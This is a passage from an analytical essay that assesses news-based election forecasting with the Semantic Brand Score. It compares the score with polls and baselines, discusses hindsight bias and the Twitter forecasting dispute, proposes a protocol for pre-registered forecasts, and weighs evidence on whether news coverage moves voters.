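| Rome second round | 2.77 | 8.06 | 13.84 | 0.58 |
| General election | 4.35 | 4.17 | 8.33 | 3.97 |

The full score was the most accurate in every vote, and connectivity alone was the least accurate. Counting mentions was at most about 2.7 points worse than the full score, and only 0.38 points worse in the general election. It would also have come closer to the result than the last polls in the referendum and the second round in Rome, though not in the other two votes when measured in points.

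It may seem odd that a score can be better than all of its parts, particularly when one of them is so poor. The reason lies in the arithmetic. A candidate's score share is a weighted average of that candidate's shares on the three parts, and each part's weight is its portion of all the candidates' scores added together. In the second round in Rome, prevalence had a weight of about 50%, diversity 28% and connectivity 22%. Raggi's shares on the three parts were 64.38%, 59.09% and 80.99%, and their weighted average is her forecast:

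0.50 × 64.38 + 0.28 × 59.09 + 0.22 × 80.99 ≈ 66.6%

Two parts were too low and the third, connectivity, was much too high, so the errors largely cancelled. Without connectivity, the sum of the other two would have given Raggi 62.5%, an error of 4.7 points instead of 0.58.

In the referendum, No won with 59.1% of the vote. Its share was 54.8% on prevalence, 50.9% on diversity and 69.2% on connectivity. In both votes, diversity pointed to a result nearer to a tie, while connectivity pointed to a landslide for the winner.

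This may well be a general property of the two measurements. A new mention of a famous name often brings in words that have already appeared beside it, so the number of different neighbours grows more slowly than the number of mentions. But shortest paths run mostly through a few very well-connected words, so a modest lead in mentions can become a huge lead in connectivity. If these patterns are general, the full score will always fall between a measurement that understates the gap and one that overstates it. That worked for two votes in which the winner had 59% and 67%, but it may not work in a close race, or in one where the leader is far more prominent than popular.

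The benefit of the full SBS is less clear when there are more than two options. In the first round in Rome, diversity alone had an average error only 0.03 points higher than the full score. In the weekly table, counting mentions gave a smaller MAE than the SBS in eleven of the seventeen weeks, and a smaller MAPE also in eleven. Averaged over all the weeks, the error in Rome was 9.8 points for mentions and 10.4 for the SBS. In the general election, both averaged 4.8.

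Fronzetti Colladon acknowledges that the separate parts sometimes did slightly better. He argues against relying on just one because each gives only a partial view of a candidate's importance, and because the most accurate part changes between votes and over time. That is a fair argument against switching between diversity and connectivity from week to week, but a weaker one against counting mentions every time. Counting mentions takes less work, is easier to explain, has a natural zero, and was about as accurate over these two campaigns. The evidence for using the network comes mainly from the two votes with two options, plus the week before the other two votes.

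Evidence from the US also suggests that the amount of news coverage candidates get gives some indication of their vote share, though less than other online data does. *Wikipedia: A Challenger's Best Friend?* (2020) compares vote shares in US congressional elections with two ratios, one for candidates' news coverage and the other for views of their Wikipedia pages. News coverage alone explained 30% of the variation in vote share, page views alone explained 50%, and the two together explained hardly more than page views alone. The estimated effect of news coverage fell by about two thirds once the model included page views, so the two largely measure the same thing. The paper measures how closely coverage and votes were related and does not test a forecast, but it covers many races, while the Italian study covers four votes.

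### Later and independent uses

Roma Tre University's record of Fronzetti Colladon's study lists 30 citations in Scopus and 22 in Web of Science, two databases of academic papers. No later work, by him or anyone else, appears to include a second test of the SBS against an election result. There seems to be no published SBS forecast of any Italian vote since 2018.

The later political applications take a different approach. Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa's analysis of the 2020 Democratic primaries covered news from 10 to 25 November 2019, more than two months before the first primary contest, and did not forecast votes. They included the four candidates who were above 5% in a national polling average. Joe Biden had the highest score and went on to win the nomination. Elizabeth Warren was second, ahead of Pete Buttigieg and Bernie Sanders, but Sanders became Biden's last serious rival.

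Cancellieri and colleagues returned to the same primaries with news from 25 February to 2 March 2020, the week before Super Tuesday on 3 March. Their software suggests which words a brand should associate itself with to improve its connectivity, and they wanted to see whether it would point to South Carolina, where a victory had revived Biden's campaign. They chose that week on the grounds that the Italian study had found the final week before a vote to be the most informative, but that study had found the final week to be worse than the one before it. The mistake does little harm to their purpose, but it shows how easily one paper can misstate another's finding about lead time.

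Greco, Fronzetti Colladon and Polli (2020), in *Text mining e social media*, applied the SBS to Twitter during the Italian government crisis of August 2019, when the League's leader, Matteo Salvini, broke with his coalition partners and demanded a new election. They used 99,000 tweets containing his name, more than three quarters of which were retweets. With a separate technique, they sorted the tweets into four views of his decision, such as a desperate move or political suicide, and the three negative views made up 73% of the total. They used the SBS only to measure how important each view was. They describe the two techniques as tools for studying and predicting how people vote, but no election followed the crisis, so the scores could not be compared with a result.

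Other researchers have studied Salvini's prominence in two campaigns of that period without using the SBS. The first was for the European election of May 2019. Comin & Partners' *Europee 2019* (2019) summarises a study by the universities of Milan, Siena and Turin with the Osservatorio di Pavia, a media research institute. The study found that Salvini dominated television, the press and social media, although the attention was often critical. His party finished first with 34.3% of the vote, up from 17.4% in 2018, according to Ipsos' *Elezioni europee 2019* (2019). A forecast based on the leaders' prominence would at least have been right about the winner.

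Eight months later, the region of Emilia-Romagna elected its president. *Network analysis on political election; populist vs social emergent behaviour* (2023) describes two word networks from that campaign, one for Salvini's populist side and one for the Sardines, a protest movement that opposed him. Salvini, who was not running, was the main hub in both networks, and none of the candidates was ever a main hub. Scoring the candidates' names would have missed most of the discussion. Scoring the party leaders, as in the 2018 forecast, would probably have predicted a victory for Salvini's side, which lost.

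Each of the Italian votes in the original study now has a close successor. Italy held another constitutional referendum in September 2020, Rome elected a mayor in two rounds in October 2021, and the country held a general election in September 2022. A researcher could run the 2020 method on all of them without changing its settings. The referendum would be especially useful because Yes won with about 70% of the vote. If everyday uses of the word *no* inflate No's score, the forecast should be clearly too low for Yes.

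## Checking whether a method really predicts

A test on those later votes would be stronger evidence than the tests on the original four, because Fronzetti Colladon compared several versions of his method with results he already knew and preferred the versions that came closest. Many researchers who forecast from online data have done the same, and it makes almost any method look more accurate than it is.

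### How hindsight flatters a forecast

Suppose a method picks the winner of each two-way race by tossing a coin. It has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four races right. If an analyst tries ten unrelated versions of the method, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 48%. The analyst can then publish only that version, report every number correctly, and show readers a perfect record. Versions of a real method tend to agree with one another, so the chance is lower than with ten separate coins, but a perfect record can still be the result of luck.

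Choosing the best vote-share forecast after the result is known makes the reported error too small. Fronzetti Colladon's results for the first round in Rome include 36 text forecasts, one for each of four measures in each of nine weeks. Half of them had an average error of more than 11 points, and the best had an error of 3.00. That figure is correct for the best forecast, but it is much too optimistic as an estimate of the method's error in the next election, unless the analyst had a reason before the vote to prefer that measure and that week.

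### What the Italian study settled by looking at results

| Choice | Alternatives compared | Reason that did not depend on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Articles from the second-to-last week | All the other weeks | None (the explanations came afterwards) |
| Leaders' names | Party names, or both together | Research on politicians as brands |
| Sum of the three parts | Other formulas, such as the geometric mean | The original score of 2018 was a sum |
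| Weekly scores | Daily scores | More articles per score, easier comparison with polls |
| First 30% of each article | Whole articles | Less computing, a rough match to reading habits |

Three sets of names, two formulas, two time units and two text lengths make 24 versions of the method. With eight weeks to choose from in the general election, an analyst could produce nearly 200 forecasts of a single vote. Fronzetti Colladon probably didn't try every combination, and he reports the comparisons, so readers can allow for them. Four of the five choices also had some independent justification, but the one-week lead time had none, and it matters the most because the errors changed so much from week to week.

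An analyst can roughly check that rule with his weekly figures by finding the best week in one election and seeing how well it works in the other. In Rome, the MAE was smallest one week before the vote. The same week in the general election gives an MAE of 3.97 points, which is reasonable, although the best week there gave 2.50. But an analyst who started with the general election would have chosen the forecast from six weeks before the vote, which had an MAE of 13.90 in Rome. With the MAPE, the same week is best in both elections, so the rule passes. The evidence for the rule therefore depends on the error measure and on which election the analyst studied first.

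Fronzetti Colladon's forecast for the Rome runoff, the most accurate of his four, doesn't support the one-week rule either, because it used the whole interval between the two rounds. Under the rule, he would have stopped at 12 June and ignored the last six days.

### Easy and hard baselines

An error of 3 points means little unless we know how accurate a forecast could have been without the method. A baseline is a simple forecast that a new method must beat to show that it adds information.

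The simplest baseline gives every option the same share. Equal shares have an MAE of about 7.8 points in the first round in Rome and about 8.7 in the 2018 general election. A forecast of 50% misses the Yes vote in the referendum by 9.1 points and Raggi's share in the runoff by about 17. The four published text forecasts all did much better than this, but almost anyone who had followed the campaign would have too. Nobody expected Free and Equal, a small new party on the left, to win as many votes as the Five Star Movement. Equal shares do even worse on the MAPE, about 114% for the general election, because they give nearly 17% of the vote to two parties that won less than 5% each. Beating equal shares is a minimum requirement, but the text forecasts for Rome failed to do so in most weeks.

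The first round provided a much better baseline for the runoff. Raggi had won 58.6% of the votes cast for her and Giachetti, and using that share as the forecast gives an error of 8.55 points. The last polls missed by more than 10 points, so beating them was too easy a test in that race. The text forecast's error was about eight points smaller than the baseline's, which is a real success, but only for one forecast in one race.

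A coin toss is too easy a baseline for a method that picks winners. In *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, Gayo-Avello (2012) repeats a suggestion he made with Metaxas and Mustafaraj the year before, which is to compare the method with always picking the incumbent. They pointed out that incumbents have historically won about nine times out of ten, so a method that gets 80% of races right may be worse than this baseline. For vote shares, he proposes using the results of the previous election as the baseline. This has problems when parties are new, merge or split, but it shows how hard an election was to predict.

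A current average of polls is usually harder to beat. *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) uses a simple average of state polls as the baseline for a more elaborate statistical model, with data from a week before the vote. Six states and Washington, D.C. had no eligible polls after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate. Both methods predict the same outcome in these places, so these places add to both counts of correct calls without showing which method is better. Safe seats have the same effect in any comparison based on predicting winners.

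During a poll blackout, the public has no current polling average, so the fairest baselines are the last published polls and a plain count of mentions in the same articles. Comparing the method with the polls shows whether the text adds anything to what people already knew, and with the count, whether the network adds anything to the text.

### The dispute over Twitter

Researchers faced most of these problems ten years before the Italian study, when they tried to forecast elections from Twitter. The dispute began with Germany's federal election of 27 September 2009. Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, collected 104,003 tweets that named one of the six parties in parliament or one of their prominent politicians. They used each party's share of the party mentions to forecast its share of the vote. The forecast ranked the parties correctly, with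 an MAE of 1.65 points, which they said "comes close to traditional election polls". As a precedent, they cited Jean Véronis's finding that counting candidates' mentions in the press predicted the 2007 French presidential election better than many polls did.

The result was surprising because 4% of the users had written more than 40% of the messages. Tumasjan and colleagues acknowledged that these users might not represent the electorate. They suggested that the large number of participants might have kept the most active ones from distorting the result.

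Jungherr and colleagues showed that adding the Pirate Party, which had many online supporters but few voters, made the forecast badly wrong. They also objected to the dates. Tumasjan and colleagues had counted tweets from 13 August to 19 September, eight days before the vote, without explaining either date. Jungherr and colleagues tried seven periods on their own collection of tweets, and the original dates gave the smallest error, 1.51 points. Continuing the count to election day raised the error to 2.13, and using only the last three days of the original period raised it to 3.34.

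The German forecast, like the Italian ones, got worse when it included the final week. That could be a real pattern in campaigns, but in both cases the researchers compared the periods after the results were known, so it should be tested on new elections.

Tumasjan and colleagues replied in 2011. According to Gayo-Avello's survey of the field, *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), they said that Twitter should complement polls, not replace them, and that prediction had not been their main finding. He thought they were retreating, and pointed out that their original title began with "Predicting Elections with Twitter". His criticism is a little unfair on the first point, since their 2010 paper had already suggested that Twitter might complement polls. But comparing tweets with the election result cannot show whether tweets add anything to the polls.

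Gayo-Avello's main complaint was that he had not found a single paper that predicted a future result. All of them explained, after the vote, how somebody could have predicted it. He also suspected a "file drawer" effect, in which researchers publish their successes but not their failures. In his meta-analysis, he compared the published errors with those of his baseline, the previous election's results.

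| Election | Repeating the previous result (MAE, points) | Counting tweets (MAE, points) |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2008 (selected states) | 5.86 | 15.87 |
| German federal election, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 |
| US elections, 2010 (six races) | 8.85 | 17.12 |
| Irish general election, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 |
| Singaporean general election, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 |
| Dutch Senate election, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 |

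Counting tweets beat the baseline in three elections and lost to it in three. With the Pirates left out, the German forecast had a smaller error than the previous result even in the worst of its seven periods. But counting tweets lost by larger margins than it won by, and the tweet counts that did well had all left out minor parties. Gayo-Avello concluded that the good results could be due to chance or to unintentional data dredging, which means searching through many versions of an analysis until one fits.

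The Singaporean case is especially relevant to Italy. Singapore bans polls before an election, so a text signal would be more useful there than almost anywhere else. But a forecaster who predicted a repeat of the last election's result would have been more accurate than one who used Twitter.

The six American races of 2010 also show that picking the winner can be a poor measure of accuracy. Tweet counts identified three of the six winners, no better than chance. They picked the right winner in Kentucky with an average error of 39.6 points, but the wrong one in Massachusetts with an error of 6.3 points. Gayo-Avello's own study of the 2008 presidential race had a similar flaw. The tweet-based forecast correctly predicted Barack Obama's victory, but it also predicted that he would win Texas, which he lost.

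Livne and colleagues (2011) measured how much Twitter data improved predictions of the 2010 US congressional races, using a comparison that later work could copy. They first predicted the winners from facts such as party and incumbency, and got 81.5% right. Adding the content of candidates' tweets raised this to 83.8%, and adding the links between candidates' accounts raised it to about 88%. The Twitter data therefore added about 6.5 points, which readers couldn't have known from the 88% figure alone.

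Huberty published forecasts before the 2012 congressional elections, a test the others had left out. His model had done well on 2010 races held back from training, but it lost its advantage in 2012. Held-back races are a useful test, but they share the issues and national mood of the races used for training, so only a new election tests whether a model still works when these change. Fronzetti Colladon himself cites Huberty's 2015 conclusion that many social media methods fail as true forecasts and cannot replace polls.

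### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Newer studies use more data and better software, but several of them still analyze elections after the fact.

Search data have one clear advantage over news because they come from the public rather than from journalists. In *Applying Google trends to analyze electoral Outcomes*, Erokhin (2025) used Google's public figures on how often people search for a name to study single-round national elections in 2024. For each day of the final week, he divided the searches for each candidate or party by the searches for all the main contenders, so that the shares added up to 100%. These shares were more strongly associated with the results than the raw figures were. The score share is calculated in the same way, so it also depends on which contenders are included.

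An association across countries is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a small forecast error. Suppose forecasts based on searches give the winners of two races 80% and 70% of the vote, and they receive 65% and 60%. In each race the candidate with more searches got more votes, and a straight line fits both results perfectly, yet the forecasts missed by 15 and 10 points. Erokhin says search data are useful for description. He also warns that the figures don't distinguish people who search for a candidate out of enthusiasm from those who have heard about a scandal, and that search habits vary between regions and groups.

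Candidates' own posts are another possible source. Afonso, Rita and António (2025), in *Using Candidates' Tweets to Predict an Election Outcome*, collected 61,425 tweets by candidates in the 35 US Senate races of 2022, from 1 March to the day before the vote. They examined whether winners wrote more about local or national matters, and whether winners kept to their party's usual topics. They found a modest but statistically significant correlation between the kind of topics candidates wrote about and how close the race was. Keeping to the party's topics made no significant difference to winning. Models that predicted only who would win did better than models that predicted vote shares.

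The study's list of results has 98 candidates, of whom 35 won. A baseline that ignores the tweets and predicts that every candidate will lose is therefore right for 63 of them, or 64%. Many of the losers were minor-party candidates whom nobody expected to win. So a model's accuracy is weak evidence that tweets predict results unless the model does well in contests between Republicans and Democrats.

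*Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, published in November 2026, examines the 2020 American presidential election. It reports several patterns in who shares whose posts that recur across states and correspond to how those states voted. It presents retweets as a possible complement to other evidence and warns against reading them as individual votes. But 45 of the 50 states voted for the same party in 2020 as in 2016, so the previous result already predicted most of the map. Retweets would improve on that prediction only if they identified the five states that changed.

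Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a forecast was made before the result was known. *Predicting the winner of the US 2024 elections using trust analytics* (Budzynska and Gajewska, 2024) measured how much trust and distrust social media users expressed in the two candidates, and named Donald Trump as the winner. The paper dates from November 2024, the month of the election, and one version is dated 23 October 2025. Anyone who wants to count it as a successful prediction has to find the day it first appeared and check that the text has not changed since. Even then, a random guess between two candidates would be right half the time.

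The best recent example of forward testing is from Finland, where Vepsäläinen and his colleagues published forecasts before the parliamentary elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023 (Vepsäläinen, 2025, *Forecasting Future Events with Publicly Accessible Online Data*). The first model relied on Facebook, and the last combined social media with candidates' electoral history and personal attributes. Accuracy improved each time and approached that of the polls, but never matched it.

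The Finnish forecasts are more convincing than a closer fit found afterwards, because they could have failed in public. But the model changed between elections, so the three votes did not test the same method three times. The later versions also used much more than online attention. Part of the improvement may have come from knowing how many votes a candidate had won before, which can be known without social media. Vepsäläinen thinks such models are most promising when combined with polls. The models also estimate support for each candidate, while Finnish polls usually cover only parties.

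### Testing the score on consumer confidence

The evidence is so thin mainly because elections are rare. A monthly survey gives a researcher twelve results a year. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues tested the SBS on a monthly index of Italian consumer confidence, which the national statistics institute calculates from survey questions about household finances and the economy. They scored 59 words and groups of words, such as "unemployment", "interest rate" and "family", in each week's news from January 2017 to August 2020. That gave them 191 weekly scores for each keyword and 44 months of the index, while the election study had four votes.

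They then applied Granger causality tests, which show whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another, beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Despite the name, these tests do not show that the news caused the change. Of the 59 keywords, 16 (27%) helped predict the overall index, and 61% helped predict the part about personal finances.

At the loosest significance level in the study, 10%, chance alone would produce about six successes among 59 unrelated keywords, clearly fewer than the sixteen found. But for one personal finance question, about the household's economic situation, all 59 keywords were strongly significant, including "PC", "oil" and "strikes". If every word predicts the answer, the cause may be how the researchers built the series rather than the importance of any particular word in the news.

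One possible problem is how the study matched monthly survey answers with weekly news. It drew a smooth curve through the monthly values and took a figure for each week from that curve. This produces more data points but no more survey answers, so the real number of observations stays close to 44. The curve between two surveys also depends on the later one, so each weekly figure contains information nobody had at the time. A stricter test would fit the model on 2017 to 2019 and then forecast each monthly survey of 2020, using only what was available on that date. The study has enough data for this test, although four elections would be too few.

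A text signal that works for consumer confidence may not work for elections, even in the same country and with the same software. *From Tweets to Polls*, by O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, compared the wording of tweets with several American surveys from 2008 and 2009. According to Gayo-Avello's summary, the tweets followed consumer confidence and approval of the president, but did not correlate with the polls for the 2008 presidential election.

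### A protocol for the next election

Most of these problems can be remedied by making the decisions before the result exists. Gayo-Avello argued that there are elections virtually all the time, so anyone with a method should predict a future one. For a forecast based on the SBS, this involves four steps.

1. **Fix every choice.** The analyst writes down the database, search terms, dates, share of each article, treatment of duplicates, name list, window, pruning threshold and conversion formula. The plan also has to include a rule for choosing parties, such as all those above 3% in the last published polls. (Fronzetti Colladon used 3% of the actual vote, which nobody can know in advance.) If two settings seem equally good, the analyst can plan to publish both forecasts and say which one counts. The Italian study came out before the votes of 2020, 2021 and 2022, so its published settings can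 serve as a plan for those elections. The analyst would still have to settle whatever the study left open, such as how to count the word *no*, without looking at which answer helps.

2. **Publish before the vote.** A public archive that records the date of every version is enough. *Matching-LLM* (2024), which forecasts with a language model, appeared in such an archive on 3 November 2024, two days before the American election, and a version with German forecasts followed on 11 February 2025, twelve days before that vote. In a country with a poll blackout, the analyst should check whether the ban also covers text forecasts. If it does, one solution is to publish only a digital fingerprint of the forecast file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and to release the file itself once voting ends.

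3. **Name the baseline and the error measure.** For most elections, the plan should include the last published polls, the previous result and a count of mentions in the same corpus. For a runoff, it should include the finalists' shares from the first round. Choosing between the MAE and the MAPE in advance matters as well, because in 2018 the text forecast lost to the polls on the first and beat them on the second.

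4. **Report every election tried.** A method that is no better than its baseline will still win about half the time. If twenty teams each test such a method on one election and only the winners publish, readers will see about ten successes and no failures. If one team lists five elections in advance and beats the baseline in all five, the chance of that happening by luck is about 3%.

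## What coverage reveals about voters and what it misses

Even a long run of accurate forecasts would not explain why the news matched the results. Coverage might sway voters, popular candidates might attract coverage, or journalists might read the polls and write about whoever is ahead. The explanation determines how much a text signal can add to polls and when it is likely to fail.

### Three reasons for a match

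Suppose that a candidate for mayor gains support in the same month as she gets more coverage.

If coverage sways voters, a candidate's support should rise after she gets extra articles, even when the reason for the articles has nothing to do with her popularity, such as a burglary at her house.

If popularity attracts coverage, a candidate's support rises before her coverage does. Reporters notice that her meetings are full, and editors notice that readers click on stories about her. The text signal then lags behind public opinion, but it can still contain information that the polls lack, because a reporter can see a full hall in a week when no pollster is interviewing anyone.

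If journalists follow the polls, coverage rises after a good poll, whether or not the poll is right. Suppose the polls put a candidate at 30% when her true support is 25%. Journalists treat her as a 30% candidate, and her score share moves towards 30%. The score share then reproduces the polls' error after a delay and adds no independent evidence, though an analyst who sees the two figures agree may take this as confirmation.

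Journalists have reasons to rely on polls. Reuning and Dietrich, in *Media Coverage, Public Interest, and Support in the 2016 Republican Invisible Primary*, point out that polls are the most convenient measure of a candidate's chances and that news organisations pay for many of them. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), most coverage of the 2016 American presidential election treated it as a horse race, and such reports tend to leave out candidates who seem to have no chance. Following the polls was partly official policy in Britain, where the BBC and the broadcasting regulator Ofcom cited poll and election results in 2015 to justify giving the UK Independence Party (UKIP) coverage on the scale of the larger parties, according to Murphy and Devine in *Does Media Coverage Drive Public Support for UKIP*.

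The Italian figures rule out the possibility that journalists simply divided their attention in proportion to the polls. If they had, the text forecasts before the first round in Rome would have been much better. Those forecasts were further from the result than the polls in every week that had both, sometimes by more than ten points. In the referendum, too, the text forecast differed from the polls, though there it was closer to the result. But journalists can also follow polls loosely, by writing more about whoever is rising, so some of the useful information in the scores may still have come from polls.

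The three processes can also operate together. In the 2017 French presidential election, coverage of Marine Le Pen increased once polls suggested that she could finish first in the opening round, and her poll numbers then dropped. *Modelling the Impact of Scandals* (2021) hypothesizes that polls and coverage affected each other. If so, her strong polling led to coverage that then reduced her support, and a high score share would have been a bad sign for her.

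### What a Granger test can show

To find out which came first, researchers often use the Granger test, as Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues did for consumer confidence. Albanese, Pinto and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Mass Media influence using natural language processing and time series analysis*, used a simple version for the 2016 American campaign. They found that daily changes in Hillary Clinton's poll lead over Donald Trump looked like pure chance, so knowing the past leads did not help to predict the next change. They then added the coverage of a topic some days earlier:

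Change in lead(t + τ) = β × change in coverage(t) + noise

Here t is the day and τ is the delay. If β differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the coverage helps to predict the polls.

That is valuable to a forecaster, who can predict next week's polls without knowing whether the news affects them, as long as the relationship lasts. But the test is much weaker evidence about causes.

One problem is that a hidden common cause can make coverage predict the polls without affecting them. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) gives an example in which an unobserved factor affects one series after two steps and another after four. The series affected first then helps to predict the other, although neither affects the other. In a campaign, the factor could be a televised debate on Monday that goes badly for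 a candidate. Critical articles peak on Wednesday, and the candidate's support in the polls falls on Friday. In a Granger causality test, coverage would predict the polls even if every voter who changed sides had watched the debate and read nothing about it.

Polls are slow, which makes this worse. Each poll that Albanese and colleagues used took about three to five days of interviews, and they averaged the polls over a week. News appears within hours, so it can seem to lead public opinion just because it is quicker to measure.

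Coverage may influence voters even when a test finds no effect. If a front-runner gets twice as much coverage as anyone else throughout the campaign, that may win votes, but the test can't detect it because the coverage doesn't change. Monthly data can also hide influence that takes only a few days.

Stronger designs also compare people with different exposure to political news. *Blameocracy* (2025) examines support for politicians around the days when their messages blamed others without claiming credit for anything. Support was flat in the two weeks before such days, rose afterwards, and faded within two weeks. The flat period makes it unlikely that rising support prompted the messages. The increase was 1.4 percentage points among people who had recently come across political news on social media. Among those who had not, it was 0.4 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from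 zero. We would expect this pattern if the messages moved opinion, though the two groups may differ in other ways. The fading also matters for forecasting, because support gained from attention three weeks before a vote may be gone by election day.

### Clinton, Trump and four news outlets

Albanese and colleagues compared 263 national polls with 15,175 articles from *The New York Times*, Fox News, CNN and *USA Today*, from 28 July 2016 to election day. They counted how often each outlet mentioned each candidate and checked whether the counts correlated with Clinton's lead, allowing for a delay.

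In *The New York Times*, more mentions were associated with a bigger Clinton lead, with an average correlation of 0.66. The correlation was 0.43 for CNN and 0.25 for *USA Today*. For Fox News it was −0.48, so more mentions were associated with a smaller lead. In every outlet, it made no difference which candidate the articles named. For example, more articles about Trump in *The New York Times* were associated with a better position for Clinton.

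This is a problem for a method based on each name's prominence. A candidate's share of the score rises only when that candidate gains on the other, so it would miss any change that came with more coverage of both. Pooling the outlets would not help, because *The New York Times* and Fox News supplied almost equal numbers of articles and their correlations had opposite signs.

What the articles were about mattered more than their tone. Tone alone did not explain the pattern, since all four outlets, including Fox News, were on balance more favourable to Clinton than to Trump. Coverage of the economy went with a bigger Clinton lead in all four outlets, and coverage of her private email server went with a smaller one. Fox News gave more space to the emails, the Clinton Foundation and immigration, while *The New York Times* emphasised the economy and foreign affairs, and a simple count of articles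 misses these differences.

The Granger tests linked four topics to later changes in the lead, including the emails at Fox News after 19 days and the economy at three outlets after 11 to 16 days. These results need caution because five topics, four outlets and delays of up to 20 days allow about 400 tests, of which about four would give a significant result by chance at the study's 1% threshold. Albanese and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting only results that agreed with their earlier correlations. But the campaign lasted only 104 days, which leaves about 15 separate observations after weekly averaging.

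Albanese and colleagues also suggest that the emails were a key factor in the result because Fox News and CNN covered them heavily in the last week. This does not fit the 19-day delay between coverage and polls, since articles from the first week of November would have moved the polls in the second half of the month, after the election. They also tested only whether coverage predicted the polls, so the polls may have changed the coverage too.

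### Which moved first

Murphy and Devine tested whether news coverage predicted support for UKIP, a right-wing populist party that campaigned to take Britain out of the European Union, and whether support predicted coverage. They counted 65,416 newspaper articles from January 2004 to April 2017 and compared the monthly totals with voting intention in Ipsos MORI's polls. Past changes in coverage helped predict changes in support (p = 0.032, meaning chance alone would produce so strong a result about 3% of the time). Past changes in support did not help predict coverage (p = 0.71). Weekly data gave similar results.

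Electoral success did not always bring UKIP more coverage. The party came third in the European election of 2004, and newspapers published 829 articles about it that month. In 2009 it came second, and they published 320.

Deacon and Wring (2016) came to the opposite conclusion about UKIP. They explain the growth in its coverage mainly by its electoral advances, along with changes in communication policy and in how UKIP and its opponents dealt with the press. Both accounts could be right. Electoral success could explain why UKIP got far more coverage in 2014 than in 2006, while coverage still moved support a little from one month to the next. Murphy and Devine also found strong signs that coverage and support moved together within the same month. They acknowledge that over shorter periods each may therefore drive the other, or something else may drive both.

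Their result was somewhat weaker when they counted mentions of the party's leaders instead of the party. This matters because the Italian forecast for 2018 relied on leaders' names.

American primaries are a useful test because all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party label. Reuning and Dietrich studied eight Republican candidates from June 2015 to January 2016, before anyone had voted. For each day, they measured the candidates' shares of mentions on three television news networks, their shares of Google searches, and their support in about 200 polls. More coverage led to more searches for every candidate, but it increased poll support only for Trump. No candidate got significantly more coverage after rising in the polls.

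This counts against the idea that journalists follow the polls, at least from day to day. However, Reuning and Dietrich's measure of support combined polls from about ten days before and after each date, which blurs the timing. They also looked only at the five days after a change and could have missed a slower response. Patterson, in *Pre-Primary News Coverage of the 2016 Presidential Race*, likewise found that heavy coverage of Trump came before his rise and was unusual for a candidate with such low initial poll numbers. Zachary Scott, interviewed in Niskanen Center's *Do the Media Drive Presidential Primaries*, found that in some contests journalists turn to one candidate after another, while in others they mostly stay with the front-runners. A formula that correctly converted Trump's coverage into votes would probably have overestimated his rivals whenever they had a good week in the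 news.

*Here's Looking at You* reports that candidates who attracted more public attention, measured by Google searches, had more support in the Iowa caucuses and the New Hampshire primary. But if news coverage produces much of the searching, as Reuning and Dietrich found, search data and news are not independent evidence. Many people who search for a candidate also never vote in a primary.

The best evidence that coverage directly affects votes comes from Denmark. *Effects of election news coverage* (Hopmann, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2010) combined daily data on the main news bulletins with a daily survey, totaling 5,083 interviews, during the 2007 campaign. The more visible a party was, and the more positive its coverage, the more inclined people were to vote for it. Most of the effect came from the news as a whole rather than the particular bulletins a person had watched, though undecided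 voters also responded to what they saw themselves. This finding supports collecting articles from many outlets without knowing who reads which, as Fronzetti Colladon did. It also makes causes harder to identify, because a change in the news as a whole usually coincides with an event that people can hear about in other ways.

Findings differ in other countries. *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (Damião, Franco and colleagues, 2026) cites an Austrian study of the 2013 election in which the amount of newspaper coverage had no immediate effect on voting intentions. The paper's own data cover 21,528 news items published in five countries before the European election of June 2024. The radical right got more attention than its results or its polls warranted, especially in Austria, Germany and Ireland, and the gap widened in the final weeks. A forecast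 based on mentions would have overestimated its vote. The comparison is inexact because Damião and colleagues counted only names in headlines and web addresses and included foreign politicians from the same party family. But the widening gap is another possible reason the Italian forecasts got worse in the last week.

These studies suggest that coverage can move support, but usually by small amounts. Murphy and Devine estimate that a jump of 1,847 articles in one month, which UKIP saw in only about one month in a hundred, would have added about one percentage point to the party's support at its peak of 16%. Their whole model, including past support, explained 16% of the variation in monthly changes in support. Effects of this size can't explain why Virginia Raggi had about two thirds of both the score and the vote in Rome. The match more likely arises because strong candidates are newsworthy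 and both journalists and voters already know who they are. The text signal is therefore reasonably good at separating large parties from small ones, which people can usually do already, but much less reliable at detecting a three-point shift in the last fortnight.

### Biden in November 2019

A prominent candidate is not necessarily popular. The clearest example comes from Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa's analysis of the Democratic primaries. They compared four candidates' score shares with a national polling average, adjusted so that the four candidates' polling figures added up to 100%.

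| Candidate | Polling average | Adjusted polls | Score share | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 27% | 36.0% | 40.0% | +4.0 |
| Elizabeth Warren | 22% | 29.3% | 23.1% | −6.2 |
| Bernie Sanders | 18% | 24.0% | 20.6% | −3.4 |
| Pete Buttigieg | 8% | 10.7% | 16.3% | +5.6 |

Both columns rank the candidates in the same order, and the average gap is 4.8 points. Giving each candidate 25% would have missed the polls by 7.7 points on average, so the scores did contain some information about relative standing. But Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa never checked the scores against a vote. The table shows only how closely the news scores matched the polls, and it would look much the same if journalists had been following those polls.

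The words that contributed to Biden's score make the resemblance less impressive. Those most often associated with him included "Burisma", "Hunter", "investigation" and "son". Burisma was a Ukrainian energy company with Biden's son Hunter on its board, and Trump faced impeachment over his attempts to have Ukraine investigate the Bidens. When Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa divided the network into topics, Biden was in a group with words such as "testify", "hearings" and "ambassadors". His three rivals were in another group, with words about the primaries and the election.

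So a large part of Biden's score came from a story about whether to remove a Republican president, though nobody knows how large. If it was half, and the other candidates' scores stayed the same, removing it would reduce his share from 40% to 25%, eleven points below his adjusted poll figure of 36%. The closeness of 40% to 36% may therefore be a coincidence. An analyst could measure the story's effect by removing the impeachment articles and rebuilding the network.

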